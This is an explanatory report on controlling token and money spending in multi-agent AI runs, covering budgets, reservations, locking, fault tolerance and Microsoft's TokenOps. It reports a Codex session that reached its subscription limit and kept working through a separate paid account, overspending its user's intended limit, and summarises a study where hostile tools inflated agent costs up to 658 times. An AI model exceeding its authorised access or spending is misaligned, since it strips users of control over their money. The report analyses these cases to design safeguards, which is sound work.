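Two runs with almost the same number of agents can differ widely in usage. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, compares Codex runs on two computers in the same household. One ran 360 subagents overnight from an old session with a long history, and the other ran 352 from a new session with the same setup. The first used 2.6 times as much as the second, and its owner had 4 per cent of the allowance left by morning.

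The user concluded that each subagent had started with a copy of its parent's history. Another forum member had Codex examine its own source code and found a plausible mechanism. By default, a new subagent received the parent's retained conversation, except for some material, such as the model's reasoning. The member found no setting to change that default. Users could only instruct the agent to request a shorter history each time, and the agent might not comply.

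Input tokens per attempt would have revealed this, because the ratio would have risen on the first call of the first subagent. Fan-out and the number of agents would not have, because the number of subagents differed by only 2 per cent between the two runs. The copied history need not be very long to produce the effect. For the subagents in the earlier example, which start with 10,000 tokens and make 15 calls each, about 37,000 tokens of copied history would raise token use per subagent by the factor the user saw, leaving caching aside.

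The comparison is informative because the two setups were so similar, but it was not a controlled experiment. The root agent in the old session also had to reread its long history with every call, so part of the difference may be unrelated to the subagents. The two sets of tasks may also have differed. The figures come from the user's own audit, and the reading of the source code supports the explanation but does not confirm the factor of 2.6.

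A small team of agents can also use a very large number of tokens, for related reasons. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack reports that a single prompt kept an agent working for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived teammates used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, or about 106 million each. The whole run used about 45 times the median of 79.8 million tokens that the same developer had reported earlier. It would never have reached a limit of 100 agents, but a warning set at three times the median would have gone off before the run had used 7 per cent of its eventual total.

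### Restarts without results

In *GPT-5.6*, another forum user describes about 25,660 calls that produced nothing. Codex was supposed to generate images on 29 July 2026, but the program became slow, its window went blank, and it asked the user to log out and back in. When the user did, the old sessions resumed. By 4 a.m. the next day, they had used up the allowance without completing an image.

The user's logs suggest that a program kept restarting its own work. One session started 76 times in 29.3 hours, and 30 others started more than once. Sessions compacted their context 399 times on 29 July, and several did so 13 or 14 times within a minute. The logs contained no errors about usage limits, logins or image generation. The user suspects that the program couldn't keep a stable context, so it kept compacting, restarting and resuming with the same problem. If so, the loop resembled a metastable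 failure, though nobody has established what triggered it or whether the trigger had ended.

Call amplification is a poor guide to this case because the user's larger jobs earlier in July had made more calls and finished normally. Restarts can also hide growth in calls. The user counted about 280 session launches over roughly 32 hours, and a monitoring system that treated each launch as a new request would have reported something like 90 calls per request instead of thousands.

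The number of starts per session would have been far more revealing. It should be one unless a user reopens the session. Seventy-six starts in 29.3 hours is an average of one every 23 minutes (the post gives 5.5 minutes, which doesn't match its own totals), so the third start would have come within the first hour if they were evenly spaced. Thirteen compactions in a minute would have been an even faster warning. Calls per completed image would also have risen without limit, but an operator would need to know how many calls an image normally takes.

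Everything known about the failure comes from this user's analysis of local logs. The user first reported that the sessions had used 9.31 billion "billed tokens", but withdrew that statement after finding that 97.9 per cent of them were cached, which leaves about 196 million uncached tokens.

### Spending that the ratios miss

In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota* (2026), a user reports that a background feature wrote 572 summaries of recent activity in under twelve hours, mostly outside working hours. It wrote about one a minute, although the file names suggested one every ten minutes. The user had not requested any of the summaries individually, so calls per root request would have had a denominator of zero. If the file names reflected the intended schedule, comparing the actual rate with the scheduled one would have shown a tenfold excess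 within the first ten minutes.

Calls can also be missing from the agent's own record. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) describes a developer who had ten Codex sessions analysing images and videos, each instructed to continue until its batch was complete. One session reached the developer's subscription limit and carried on through a separate account that charged for each call. A billing export showed 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens in one day, costing about $453. Codex's request log showed none of these requests because they came from programs the agent had written. The agent also used a second provider, but the developer couldn't separate those charges from normal use.

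This is the best documented of the user reports, with invoices and parts of the session transcript as well as the export. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that such calls would be billed separately from the subscription. The developer's July bill was $812.47, although they had set a monthly spending limit of $600.

The run was not a runaway by the definition used here, since the calls appear to have advanced the task. The agent failed by spending money its user had not meant to authorise. No ratio calculated from the agent's log would have risen. The first call on the separate account would have been enough warning, but only to someone watching that account.

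Token counters may themselves be wrong. A user reports in *Gpt-5.6*, another post on the forum, that the output count for GPT-5.6 was about nine times the number of tokens the model generated. The user believes the counter added the running total again for each block of reasoning, and that OpenAI charged for the inflated number. The comparison drew on 22,922 calls, 1,054 of them to GPT-5.6. If the user is right, measured token amplification could have jumped when an operator changed models, even though the agents did no extra work. Counting calls as well as tokens would help to distinguish a counting error from a real increase in work.

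### Deliberate cost inflation

All the cases so far were apparently accidents, but an attacker can also raise an agent's costs. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on "Beyond Max Tokens", a January 2026 study of six language models. In the study, hostile tools raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task and gave a correct answer. That figure is the maximum, not the typical increase, and it comes from an experiment rather than a recorded attack.

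Success rates don't reveal this increase in token use, because the task still succeeds. A fixed spending limit may also miss it, since the affected queries used upwards of 60,000 tokens, which is a lot for a simple question but little for a coding agent that may use millions. Measuring token amplification against a baseline for the same kind of query would reveal the increase during the first affected run. An operator who waited for the monthly bill would see only a higher total.

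## Enforcing one budget across many agents

A run budget is a single spending limit for all the agents and calls in a run. It would have reduced most of the losses described above, but it is hard to enforce exactly. The full price of a model call isn't known until the call ends, several agents may spend from the same budget at once, and a crash can leave the operator unsure whether a call went through.

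### What each kind of limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per agent | The length of one agent's loop | The number of agents and the cost of each step |
| Depth | Levels of delegation | How many subagents start at each level |
| Fan-out | Subagents started by one parent | Deeper levels and long loops |
| Time | How long a run lasts | How many agents work at once |
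| Money per account | The bill from one provider | Which run spends the money, and other accounts |
| Money per run | The cost of every call the system counts | Calls made outside the system, and harm that costs little |

The first four limits restrain spending only indirectly, so an agent can far exceed its budget. Khan set a spending cap of $0.0054 for an agent that kept retrying a task, and ran it in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents. Their step limits let spending reach 1,395 per cent of the cap. The limits counted steps correctly, but the price of a step varies. Time limits don't reliably cap spending either. The agent that spent about $50,000 on a corrupted record took less than an hour, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped it.

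An account limit is the hardest to evade, because the provider enforces it outside the operator's own software. But one runaway run can use up the allowance of every other run on the account. The limit also doesn't cover a second account, and one developer's Codex session switched to a second account when the subscription ran out. Khan recommends using both the provider's account limit and a budget for each run within it.

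Claude Code, Codex and LangGraph each cover only part of the table. Besides the limits on subagents described earlier, Claude Code lets the user cap the number of turns and the dollars spent when it runs unattended. Codex gained token budgets in the June 2026 release that also let it delegate without being asked. A token budget does not determine the cost, because an agent may switch to a more expensive model, as one reportedly did in the $78,000 run.

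LangGraph's recursion limit counts steps in a workflow, not levels of delegation. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared LangGraph with seven other frameworks. All eight could cap steps and time, but LangGraph only partly supported token limits, and none had a rule for dividing a budget among agents.

### Checking after a call or reserving before it

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to add up the cost of finished calls and stop when the total reaches the limit, but the last call can still exceed it. Suppose a prompt has 20,000 tokens, the response can have up to 8,000, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The call can cost up to 6 + 12 = 18 cents. A run with 1 cent left may start this call and end up 17 cents over budget. If twenty agents sharing that last cent each start such a call at the same moment, the run can end up $3.59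 over.

A reservation sets aside a call's maximum cost before the call is made. If that maximum is 18 cents, the system deducts 18 cents first, and refuses the call if less than that remains. If the response has only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 7.5 cents and the system returns the other 10.5 cents to the budget. This works only if the provider enforces the limit on the response's length, because otherwise the call has no maximum cost.

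Ye and Tan explain that most systems check token use afterwards because providers give the final count only when a response is complete, even if they stream the text. Some providers now report a running count, but Ye and Tan argue that exact enforcement would need more help from providers, such as a way to reserve tokens with a guaranteed limit or to interrupt a response and keep the part already written.

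Khan compared the two approaches using the retrying agent, with a budget of 2 cents and 30 trials per system. Two systems checked the cost after each call: LangGraph with an added cost check, and LiteLLM, a program that relays calls to providers and tracks their cost. Both overspent in every trial, as did LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen with only step limits. Khan's own system, which reserves budget before each call, did not overspend in any trial.

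Those 30 trials are close to one trial repeated, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time. A further 160 runs on two models, with more varied output, are better evidence. The reserving system stayed within budget in all 160 and never refused a call it should have allowed.

### Two subagents and one dollar

Reserving money does not help if two agents can reserve the same money. For example, if two subagents share a budget with $1 left and each reserves $0.80 of it for a call, they can spend $1.60 in total.

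1. Subagent A reads the balance, sees $1 and starts its call.
2. Subagent B reads the balance before the system has recorded A's cost. It also sees $1 and starts its call.
3. Both calls finish, and the run has spent $1.60.

If each subagent then writes back its own result, $1 minus $0.80, the recorded balance is 20 cents when the run is actually 60 cents over budget. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which step happens first.

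One remedy is to make the check and the deduction a single step that no other agent can interrupt, usually with a lock. A reserves $0.80, which leaves $0.20, so the system refuses B or makes it wait. If A's call costs only $0.15, the balance rises to $0.85 and B can proceed. The system holds the lock only while it changes the balance, so agents can still make calls in parallel when the balance covers them all.

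Another remedy is to give each subagent its own $0.50. This prevents a race because the subagents no longer share a budget, but neither can afford its call, even though the run's whole budget would have covered one.

### The conservation rule

Separate budgets extend naturally to a whole call tree. An agent's own spending plus its children's budgets may not exceed its budget. If B is the agent's budget, c is what it spends on its own calls, and B₁ to Bₖ are the budgets of its k children, then at all times

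c + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ ≤ B.

This rule guarantees that the whole run uses no more than the root's budget. To prove this, it is enough to show that S ≤ B for every agent, where S is the total that the agent and everything below it use.

We start with the agents that have no children. Each one's total is its own spending, so S = c, and the rule gives c ≤ B.

Now take an agent with children, and suppose the claim already holds for each child, so that S₁ ≤ B₁, S₂ ≤ B₂ and so on. Then

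S = c + S₁ + … + Sₖ ≤ c + B₁ + … + Bₖ ≤ B.

The claim therefore holds for the parent too. Repeating this step level by level from the bottom of the tree extends the claim to the root. The proof holds for any fan-out, depth or branching ratio.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for six resources at once, including tokens, seconds and retries. The proof also shows why the rule must count the parent's own spending. Otherwise, a root with $10 could give its children $6 and $4 and then spend $3 itself, for a total of $13. If every parent gave its whole budget to its children and still spent that amount itself, each level of the tree could spend $10, and a run with three levels below the root could spend $40.

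Even the example that Talluri and colleagues use to illustrate the rule contains this mistake. The root may take 30 steps and make 100 tool calls, and its three subagents' allowances add up to exactly those totals. Under the full rule, the root could not take any steps itself. OpenClaw breaks the rule in a different way, by giving subagents separate allowances.

The rule also ends chains in which each agent hands its whole task to the next. An agent must make at least one model call to delegate, so the remaining budget shrinks at every level. If the cheapest call costs 2 cents, a $10 budget allows at most 500 agents. That is still far too many useless agents, so a depth limit remains worthwhile.

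Retries need no separate rule if they draw on the same budget as the first attempt. When a child finishes, its unused money can go back to the parent. The amount the child and its descendants actually spent, which is no larger than the child's budget, then replaces that budget in the inequality.

### How a run can obey the rule and still overspend

The proof depends on each agent staying within its own budget, and dividing the total budget correctly does not ensure that. Ye and Tan tested a team of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. The agents' allocations were limited to a combined 100,000 tokens. In 50 trials on different topics, the allocations never exceeded this limit. But in one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it.

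Both results can be true because the first concerns tokens promised and the second concerns tokens used. The system divided the budget properly but checked each agent's usage only between actions. An agent that had used 39,000 tokens could therefore start one more action and finish it well over the limit. The proof fails at the step c ≤ B for an agent with no children. If the other two agents had together used the remaining 60,000 tokens, the run would have used 116,000.

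Ye and Tan present the halted agent as evidence that enforcement works. The system did stop an agent that ignored its limit, but the limit was soft, since the agent exceeded it by 40 per cent.

Their allocation rule adds up only the children's budgets, but they advise holding back 10 to 15 per cent of the total for coordination and unexpected usage. That reserve covers the parent's own usage if it is low, and could absorb a small overrun. In a budget of 100,000 tokens, the reserve would be at most 15,000, so it would not have covered an extra 16,000 if the agents had used everything else.

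In a separate experiment, Ye and Tan had one agent write code and another review it, on 70 programming problems. With a budget, the pair could use 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and both agents could see in their prompts how much was left. Without a budget, the pair had six rounds and the prompts didn't include this information. The budgeted runs used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the unbudgeted runs. They solved 37 problems, compared with 42, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small.

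The token limit itself probably didn't contribute to the saving. The reported variance across the budgeted runs is too small for even one of them to have used 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the budget information in the prompts and the limits on rounds and calls. Such prompts are useful but can't replace enforcement, because models often exceed a budget they have only been told about, especially a tight one.

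### Tests of shared budgets

Khan reproduced the race between subagents with a small program. Three subagents started at once under a shared budget of 0.06 cents, and each had one call to make. The system estimated 0.031 cents per call, and in most versions the actual cost was 0.023 cents. The table shows the results of 30 trials of each version, with amounts of money in cents.

| How the subagents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Average spent | Trials over budget |
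|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, no lock (Python) | 0.06 | 3 of 3 | 0.069 | 30 |
| One balance, lock and reservation (Python) | 0.06 | 1 of 3 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Separate budgets (Rust) | 0.06 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate budgets (Rust) | 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 0.069 | 0 |
| One balance, lock and reservation (Rust) | 0.06 | 1 of 3 | 0.001 | 0 |

Khan's summary lists three disciplined alternatives to the unlocked version, though the detailed results list four. None overspent, but one avoided it by refusing every call, because a third of 0.06 cents is less than the estimate for one call. The last version spent little because it used a much shorter prompt.

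The unlocked budget failed 30 out of 30 times because Khan designed the program so that three calls would cost more than the budget and all three subagents would check the balance before any of them recorded its cost. With a budget of 0.10 cents, the same code would have stayed within its limit. The experiment shows how the race works, and the 11 delegation entries in Khan's catalogue suggest that it also happens in practice, but neither shows how often.

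The locked versions were stricter than necessary. Two reservations come to 0.062 cents, which exceeds the budget, even though the two calls would have cost 0.046 cents and stayed within it. If the second subagent had waited instead of accepting a refusal, the first call's refund would have raised the balance to 0.037 cents, enough for a second reservation.

Rust is a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. In Khan's version, a budget is a value that code cannot copy. Dividing it among subagents uses up the original, and a program that tries to spend the original again does not compile. The compiler rejected all three of Khan's attempts to write the race this way. This check covers only spending that goes through this type of value.

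For a single agent, Rust's protection made no difference, since a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 trials. With several agents, the correctly locked Python version did as well as the Rust ones, but Rust does not rely on the programmer remembering the lock. Few agent developers can use Rust directly, since none of the 21 frameworks and tools in Khan's catalogue is written in it.

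Khan also tried a shared pool of 5 cents in Rig, a Rust framework that developers use for real products. Four subagents running at once spent 4 cents in total. The pool granted requests in the order they arrived, so one subagent made 11 calls and another only 2. A system that needs every subagent to finish would have to guarantee each a minimum share.

### The price of caution and the remaining gaps

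Reserving the highest possible cost ties up money that most calls never use. Khan's standard method typically reserves four to six times what a call ends up costing. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median was 2.5. A method that adjusts its estimates as it goes lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the prompt's tokens first brought reservations close to the true cost, but added an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

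The unspent part of each reservation is returned after the call, so high reservations matter most when many calls run at once or the budget is nearly exhausted. Suppose a run has $10, and the system reserves 50 cents for each call but each call costs only 10 cents. Twenty simultaneous calls then reserve the whole budget, although they will spend only $2. In a single-agent test with a limit of 5 cents, Khan's system served 22 of 40 tasks and stopped after spending 4.04 cents. By then its average reservation was about 1.04 cents, slightly more than the 0.96 cents left.

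Reservations can miss some charges. Reasoning models generate hidden tokens before they answer, and providers charge for them. Khan reports that these tokens can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible response and that the usual limit on response length may not cover them. In some tests, allowing for them raised reservations to 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Khan therefore recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control for these models, with a reservation system as a second layer.

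The system also relies on the provider to report usage correctly after each call. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost. Two thirds of runs went over budget, and the average overrun was 14 per cent. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every run went over, by 138 per cent on average. Checking the actual bill after every third call cut that average to 23 per cent. Under-reporting also happens in practice, for example when a user cancels a response halfway through and the final token count never arrives.

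### Crashes, lost replies and split networks

A lock or a Rust value can enforce a budget within one program, but large runs may spread over several computers, where a message can disappear or a machine can fail halfway through a budget transfer. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how such failures can break the conservation rule even when every allocation looks correct.

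In their example, a root agent has a budget of two paid calls and gives one to each of two workers, A and B. B uses its call. A sends its request, but no reply arrives. After waiting, the system assumes that A has failed and returns A's call to the root agent, which gives it to B. B uses that one too. Then A's request, which was only slow, goes through, so the run has made three paid calls on a budget of two.

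Waiting longer does not solve this, because when the timeout expires, the system still can't tell whether the request failed or is just late. Zhu and Wang's system therefore never returns money just because time has passed. It handles each paid call in four steps.

1. It moves the money from available to reserved and saves a record of the planned call.
2. Before sending anything, it marks the money as possibly spent and saves a signed permit for that one call.
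3. It sends the call through a gateway, which checks the permit and accepts each call only once, however often the request arrives.
4. When it receives a verified receipt, it records the actual charge and releases the rest.

After a crash between the first two steps, the saved record proves that the call was never sent, so a refund is safe. After a later crash, the money stays charged until the system gets a receipt or proof that the call did not happen and no longer can. The gateway can provide that proof if it has no record of accepting the call and has blocked all requests from before a certain point. If neither arrives, an administrator can write the money off, but no agent can spend it again.

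In the example, A's call would stay marked as possibly spent, B would get nothing extra, and the late request would use the money already set aside for it.

A network split creates a different problem that no protocol can fully solve. Suppose two groups of agents lose contact when one paid call remains in their shared budget. If each group must be able to use that call without hearing from the other, both may use it, because neither can tell what the other has done. Zhu and Wang prove that the only way to keep both groups working safely is to divide the money before the split. Each group can then spend its share but has to stop when that runs out, even if the other group has money left.

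A working prototype of the system passed ten tests, in which Zhu and Wang killed its programs nine times at awkward moments and checked every saved state. They also built a version that refunded money after a timeout, and the checker caught the resulting overspending. A computer separately checked all 16,592 states of a simplified model with two agents and two units of budget, and found no violation.

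These tests are small and involved no AI models. The prototype did not cover transfers of money between separate databases, which a run spread over several machines would need. The guarantees also require every paid call to pass through the gateway, and every service to enforce a maximum charge and confirm what it did. If a provider cannot confirm whether it carried out a call, the budget still cannot be overspent, but some of the money may remain permanently locked. That trade-off seems reasonable for payments and other irreversible actions. For model calls worth a few cents each, an operator might prefer a simpler system and a small reserve for errors.

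### Checking a plan before it runs

Talluri and colleagues also use the conservation rule to check the whole plan before the first model call. If a root agent with $10 plans to give three subagents $4, $4 and $3, the check rejects the plan before any money is spent. A system that checks each allocation as it happens would refuse only the third subagent, and by then the first two may have spent $8 on work that is useless without the third. The check on the whole plan passes through each agent and each link between agents once, so it is fast even for a large plan.

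This check ensures that the planned budgets fit together, but not that agents will keep to them. Talluri and colleagues assume that every tool call has a fixed, known cost. When costs vary, their guarantee covers only average spending. If each step also has a maximum cost, large overruns are unlikely.

The tracker counts usage during the run but stops an agent only after its count has reached the limit. An agent with one token left could therefore start another full call, as in Ye and Tan's trial. The check also cannot cover subagents that an agent decides to start later, so the system has to apply the rule again at each new delegation.

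Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) go further in *BAMAS* by designing the agent team to fit the budget. Their system picks the strongest models whose estimated cost fits the budget, then uses a trained policy to choose how they work together. It estimates cost by assuming 500 input tokens per call and the longest response seen in 50 sample tasks.

The designs were economical but did not always stay within budget. With a budget of 0.2 cents for each of 1,000 mathematics problems, the average cost was 0.065 cents, yet 30 problems went over. At 0.1 cents, 11 went over, and at 0.3 cents none did. Yang and colleagues consider occasional overruns inevitable because nobody can know the exact cost in advance. Reserving money before each call could have kept those 30 problems within budget, though some might then have gone unsolved.

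## Slowing, trimming and stopping a run

A run budget caps what a run can spend, but a run that hits its cap may stop without producing anything useful. Like an overloaded server, an agent system can drop some of its work so that the rest can finish. What it should drop depends on which resource is short.

### What runs short

A provider's rate limit is the closest match to a server's capacity, because it renews. If an account may send 60 requests a minute and its agents briefly try to send 80, delaying some requests solves the problem. A spending limit does not renew during a run, so waiting doesn't help, and the system has to do less work or do it more cheaply. Microsoft's *The economics of agent optimization* explains that its Foundry platform returns error 429 for a request over the rate limit and error 403 once a caller has exhausted its token quota. A program should wait after a 429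 and stop after a 403.

Human attention also renews, but slowly. Many systems hold risky actions until a person approves them. If agents send 30 actions an hour to reviewers who can properly judge 20, the backlog grows by 10 an hour, and the reviewers may start approving actions they haven't read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a budget, so each needless question about a routine action leaves less for a dangerous one. Its results come from modelling, not from studies of real reviewers.

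*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. Approving everything in a full queue to clear the backlog would defeat the purpose of the reviews.

### Agents that exhaust a shared quota

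Agents often share a quota that their instructions don't mention. OpenAI's *Error codes* states that rate limits apply to a whole organisation, not to each user, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* adds that failed requests count towards them. If the limit is 60 requests a minute and ten blocked agents each retry every five seconds, they send 120 requests a minute. Depending on how the provider counts requests, these rejected retries alone could keep the quota exhausted, a metastable failure in which no agent gets any work done.

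Retries also multiply across layers, as they do in server stacks. OpenAI's official libraries already retry some errors. If the library makes three attempts, the agent's harness calls the library three times, and the model issues the same call three times, one step can produce 27 requests. OpenAI advises developers to allow for the built-in retries before adding their own, and to limit the number of retries and the total time spent on them.

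*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies retry budgets to groups of agents. Under Google's limit of 10 per cent of total attempts, a group that makes 900 first attempts could make 100 retries, for a total of 1,000. Work to recover failed runs also needs a limit, because it competes with new work for models, test machines and reviewers.

Too few retries are also a problem. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (*HiveMind*, 2026) started 11 Claude Code agents on one account. Three failed from connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. Their program, HiveMind, sits between the agents and the provider. It halves the number of simultaneous requests after an error, gradually raises that number while responses are fast, and retries failed requests without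 showing the agent an error.

In simulations with ten or more agents competing for one quota, 72 to 100 per cent of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0 to 18 per cent under HiveMind. Most of the improvement seems to come from retrying. When Agyemang and colleagues limited simultaneous requests but switched the other features off, 9 of 11 agents still failed. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so an agent whose software already retries would probably gain less.

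### What to drop first

A run short of money can drop retries, searches that repeat earlier ones, exploratory subagents or its more expensive model. One way to rank these options is by how much each dollar spent on them adds to the chance of success. The figures below are invented for a run that has $0.80 left and needs $0.20 of it to write its final answer.

| Possible work | Cost | Added chance of success | Points per dollar |
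|---|---|---|---|
| Test the current solution | $0.10 | 10 points | 100 |
| Retry a search that timed out | $0.05 | 2 points | 40 |
| Start a subagent to explore another cause | $0.60 | 15 points | 25 |
| Repeat a search that already succeeded | $0.05 | 0 points | 0 |

The system should set aside the $0.20 first, for the same reason that an overloaded server should favour calls that end tasks. That leaves $0.60. Ranking by value per dollar selects the test and the retry, which together add 12 points if their gains add up, and the remaining $0.45 is too little for the subagent. Spending the whole $0.60 on the subagent would have added 15 points. The ranking is good for ruling out the worst options, but the system should also check whether one large item beats several small ones.

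The gains are hard to estimate. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a study from Meta, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues have a model rate each proposed action as high, medium or low value given the remaining budget. If the budget won't cover every high-value action, the model gives priority to those that settle the most open questions, then to those with the highest expected gain per call. Each round of deliberation takes at least four model calls, or 16 per cent of a 25-call budget. A ranking made at the start also soon goes out of date, because new work keeps appearing. In the simulator for *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026), a successful research task has a 30 per cent chance of starting two fact-checking tasks that the original budget did not include.

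Duplicate searches are the easiest calls to drop, because software can return the stored result. It must still rerun calls whose answer changes, such as checking whether a job has finished. Refusing a subagent before it starts is better than stopping it halfway, which may waste all the compute it has used. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) plans an agent's steps under a fixed budget of tool calls and output tokens, but counts only successful calls against the tool budget. Under that rule, an agent could repeat a failing call until it ran out of tokens.

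Switching to a cheaper model can raise costs at first, because the new model can't reuse the old one's cached computation. Suppose the new model's prices are a third of the old one's, and cached input costs a tenth of the usual price on both. Processing the existing context on the first call after the switch then costs 3.3 times as much as it would have on the old model. The switch saves money overall only from the fifth call, and by then a run near its limit may have finished.

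### Where the comparison with servers fails

A client can usually resend a failed request to a server unchanged, because the cause was a busy machine or a lost message. If 20 per cent of calls fail at random, only 0.03 per cent will fail five times in a row. But if half of those failures are malformed calls that the model will write the same way every time, 10 per cent of calls will never succeed, however many retries the system allows. In one of Khan's tests, the CrewAI framework used up its internal retries on badly formatted tool calls before its step limit could take effect.

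Models don't reliably distinguish temporary errors from those that repeating the call won't fix. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gives an example of the second kind, an edit that fails because the text to be replaced is empty. Repeating the call is the right response to a temporary error, but five of the six open models tested did so in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one never did. It therefore makes sense for software to retry after temporary errors itself and return other errors to the model, with a limit on identical failures.

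Timeouts are harder because, as with servers, a retry may repeat an action that has already taken effect. One protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request if the agent sends the same key again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a spare. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 always chose correctly. Ordinary code could store the key and resend it instead. For services that don't support such keys, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) has the software check whether the action took effect before allowing a retry, which substantially reduced duplicates.

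Stopping an agent midway is also more disruptive than refusing a web request. The refused request has usually changed nothing, but the agent may have edited half the files it meant to change, and its understanding of the task is lost. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that halts coding runs that look likely to fail and starts again, offering the new run the old one's edits. Among halted runs that would otherwise have succeeded, 18.8 per cent ended in failure when the system saved the edits as soon as it predicted failure, compared with 8.8 per cent when it let the agent make its next edit and then waited for five steps without another. An agent system therefore needs to keep some of its budget in reserve so that it can let an agent reach a good stopping point.

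### TokenOps

In August 2026, Microsoft described TokenOps, an open-source system that applies many of these ideas to a whole run. It is built on the premise that most cost controls sit in gateways, which receive separate requests under an account key and can't group them by run. TokenOps gives each run an identifier that is passed between agents and services. Code wrapped around the model and the tools records every call in a shared ledger, with the agent and step responsible. Before each call, that code checks the run's spending and then allows, changes or refuses the call.

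The ledger fixed a bug that let agents in separate processes exceed a shared spending limit. In Microsoft's test system, one agent searched the web and another, in a separate process, summarised the findings. Both carried the same run identifier, but each process counted its own spending from zero. A $2 limit therefore allowed each agent to spend $2, for a total of $4, and the system still passed every test. With one shared ledger, the summariser starts with whatever budget the researcher has left.

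The ledger does not remove every race between agents. By default, each process checks a local copy and updates the shared ledger just after its call. This is faster, but it lets two processes start calls that count on the same money. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip.

TokenOps has ten policies, each of which watches for one problem.

| Policy | When it acts | What it does |
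|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | Spending reaches the limit | Halts the run |
| Worst-case check | The next call might not fit the remaining budget | Shortens the permitted response or halts |
| Cost guard | Spending passes about 80 per cent of the budget | Switches to a cheaper model and trims the prompt, once per run |
| Step cap | The run makes too many calls | Halts the run |
| Progress guard | The same action keeps giving the same result | Adds a correction to the prompt, then halts |
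| Output runaway | A response starts repeating itself | Cancels it and allows a limited retry |
| Tool fix | The model requests a malformed or unknown tool call | Returns an explanatory error, then halts if it recurs |
| Context compaction | The prompt nears its maximum length | Removes duplicated material |
| Tool output cap | A tool returns too much data | Stores the data and passes on a reference |
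| Concurrency cap | Too many calls are running at once | Queues or rejects new ones |

Most of these try to steer the run before halting it. Microsoft describes halting as the last resort, because halting a legitimate run causes the outage the operator wanted to avoid. In one demonstration, the research agent received garbled search results and kept searching. When it had used about 80 per cent of the budget, TokenOps moved it to a cheaper model and instructed it to answer from the information it already had. TokenOps next limited the length of the response, and halted the run when spending reached the cap. After a halt, TokenOps refuses every call until an operator resumes the run.

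Enforcement uses fixed rules that trigger fixed actions based on the ledger, with no language model involved, because Microsoft does not want "the thing being governed deciding whether to stop itself". Rules also take little compute and give the same result each time. AWS similarly recommends that mature systems enforce stopping conditions outside the agent instead of relying on the agent to limit itself. However, the rules can't be used to check whether an answer is right, which would take a model or a reliable test.

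Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 scored trials across two scenarios, one built on a web-browsing agent and the other on MetaGPT, a framework for teams of agents. The mean cost of a run was 78.9 per cent lower than without controls, falling from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67 per cent (18 of 27) to 96 per cent (26 of 27).

Neither result shows whether the answers were correct. An agent told to answer from what it has will often finish sooner and at lower cost, but its answer may be worse. The controlled runs cost about a fifth as much, so they would still be cheaper per correct answer unless their success rate fell to about a fifth of the rate without controls. That average saving doesn't help someone who needs a particular answer to be right. Microsoft compared TokenOps only with having no controls, so the test can't show whether steering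 works better than a simple cap. Microsoft has not yet measured how often the system halts runs that would have succeeded, and results from runs costing a few cents are weak evidence of how it would handle runs costing thousands of dollars.

### Telling the model what is left

A system can also tell the model how much of its budget it has used and let it economise, instead of enforcing a limit from outside. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) does this by adding each tool's used and remaining budget to the prompt at every step. Such messages can change behaviour substantially, and they probably contributed to the tenfold drop in tokens that Ye and Tan saw with their pair of coding agents. But the model may either waste less or give up too soon.

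Dahal and colleagues offer the best recent evidence on how differently agents use the same information. Their agent has a controller that reviews progress, proposes further work, weighs it against the remaining budget and assigns it to workers. They compared it with a simpler agent that used the same workers but chose each action in a single step from its full history. Both agents, and the commercial ones in the study, received running totals of calls used and left. In the hardest test, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program it can run but whose code it can't see, and is scored on the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes.

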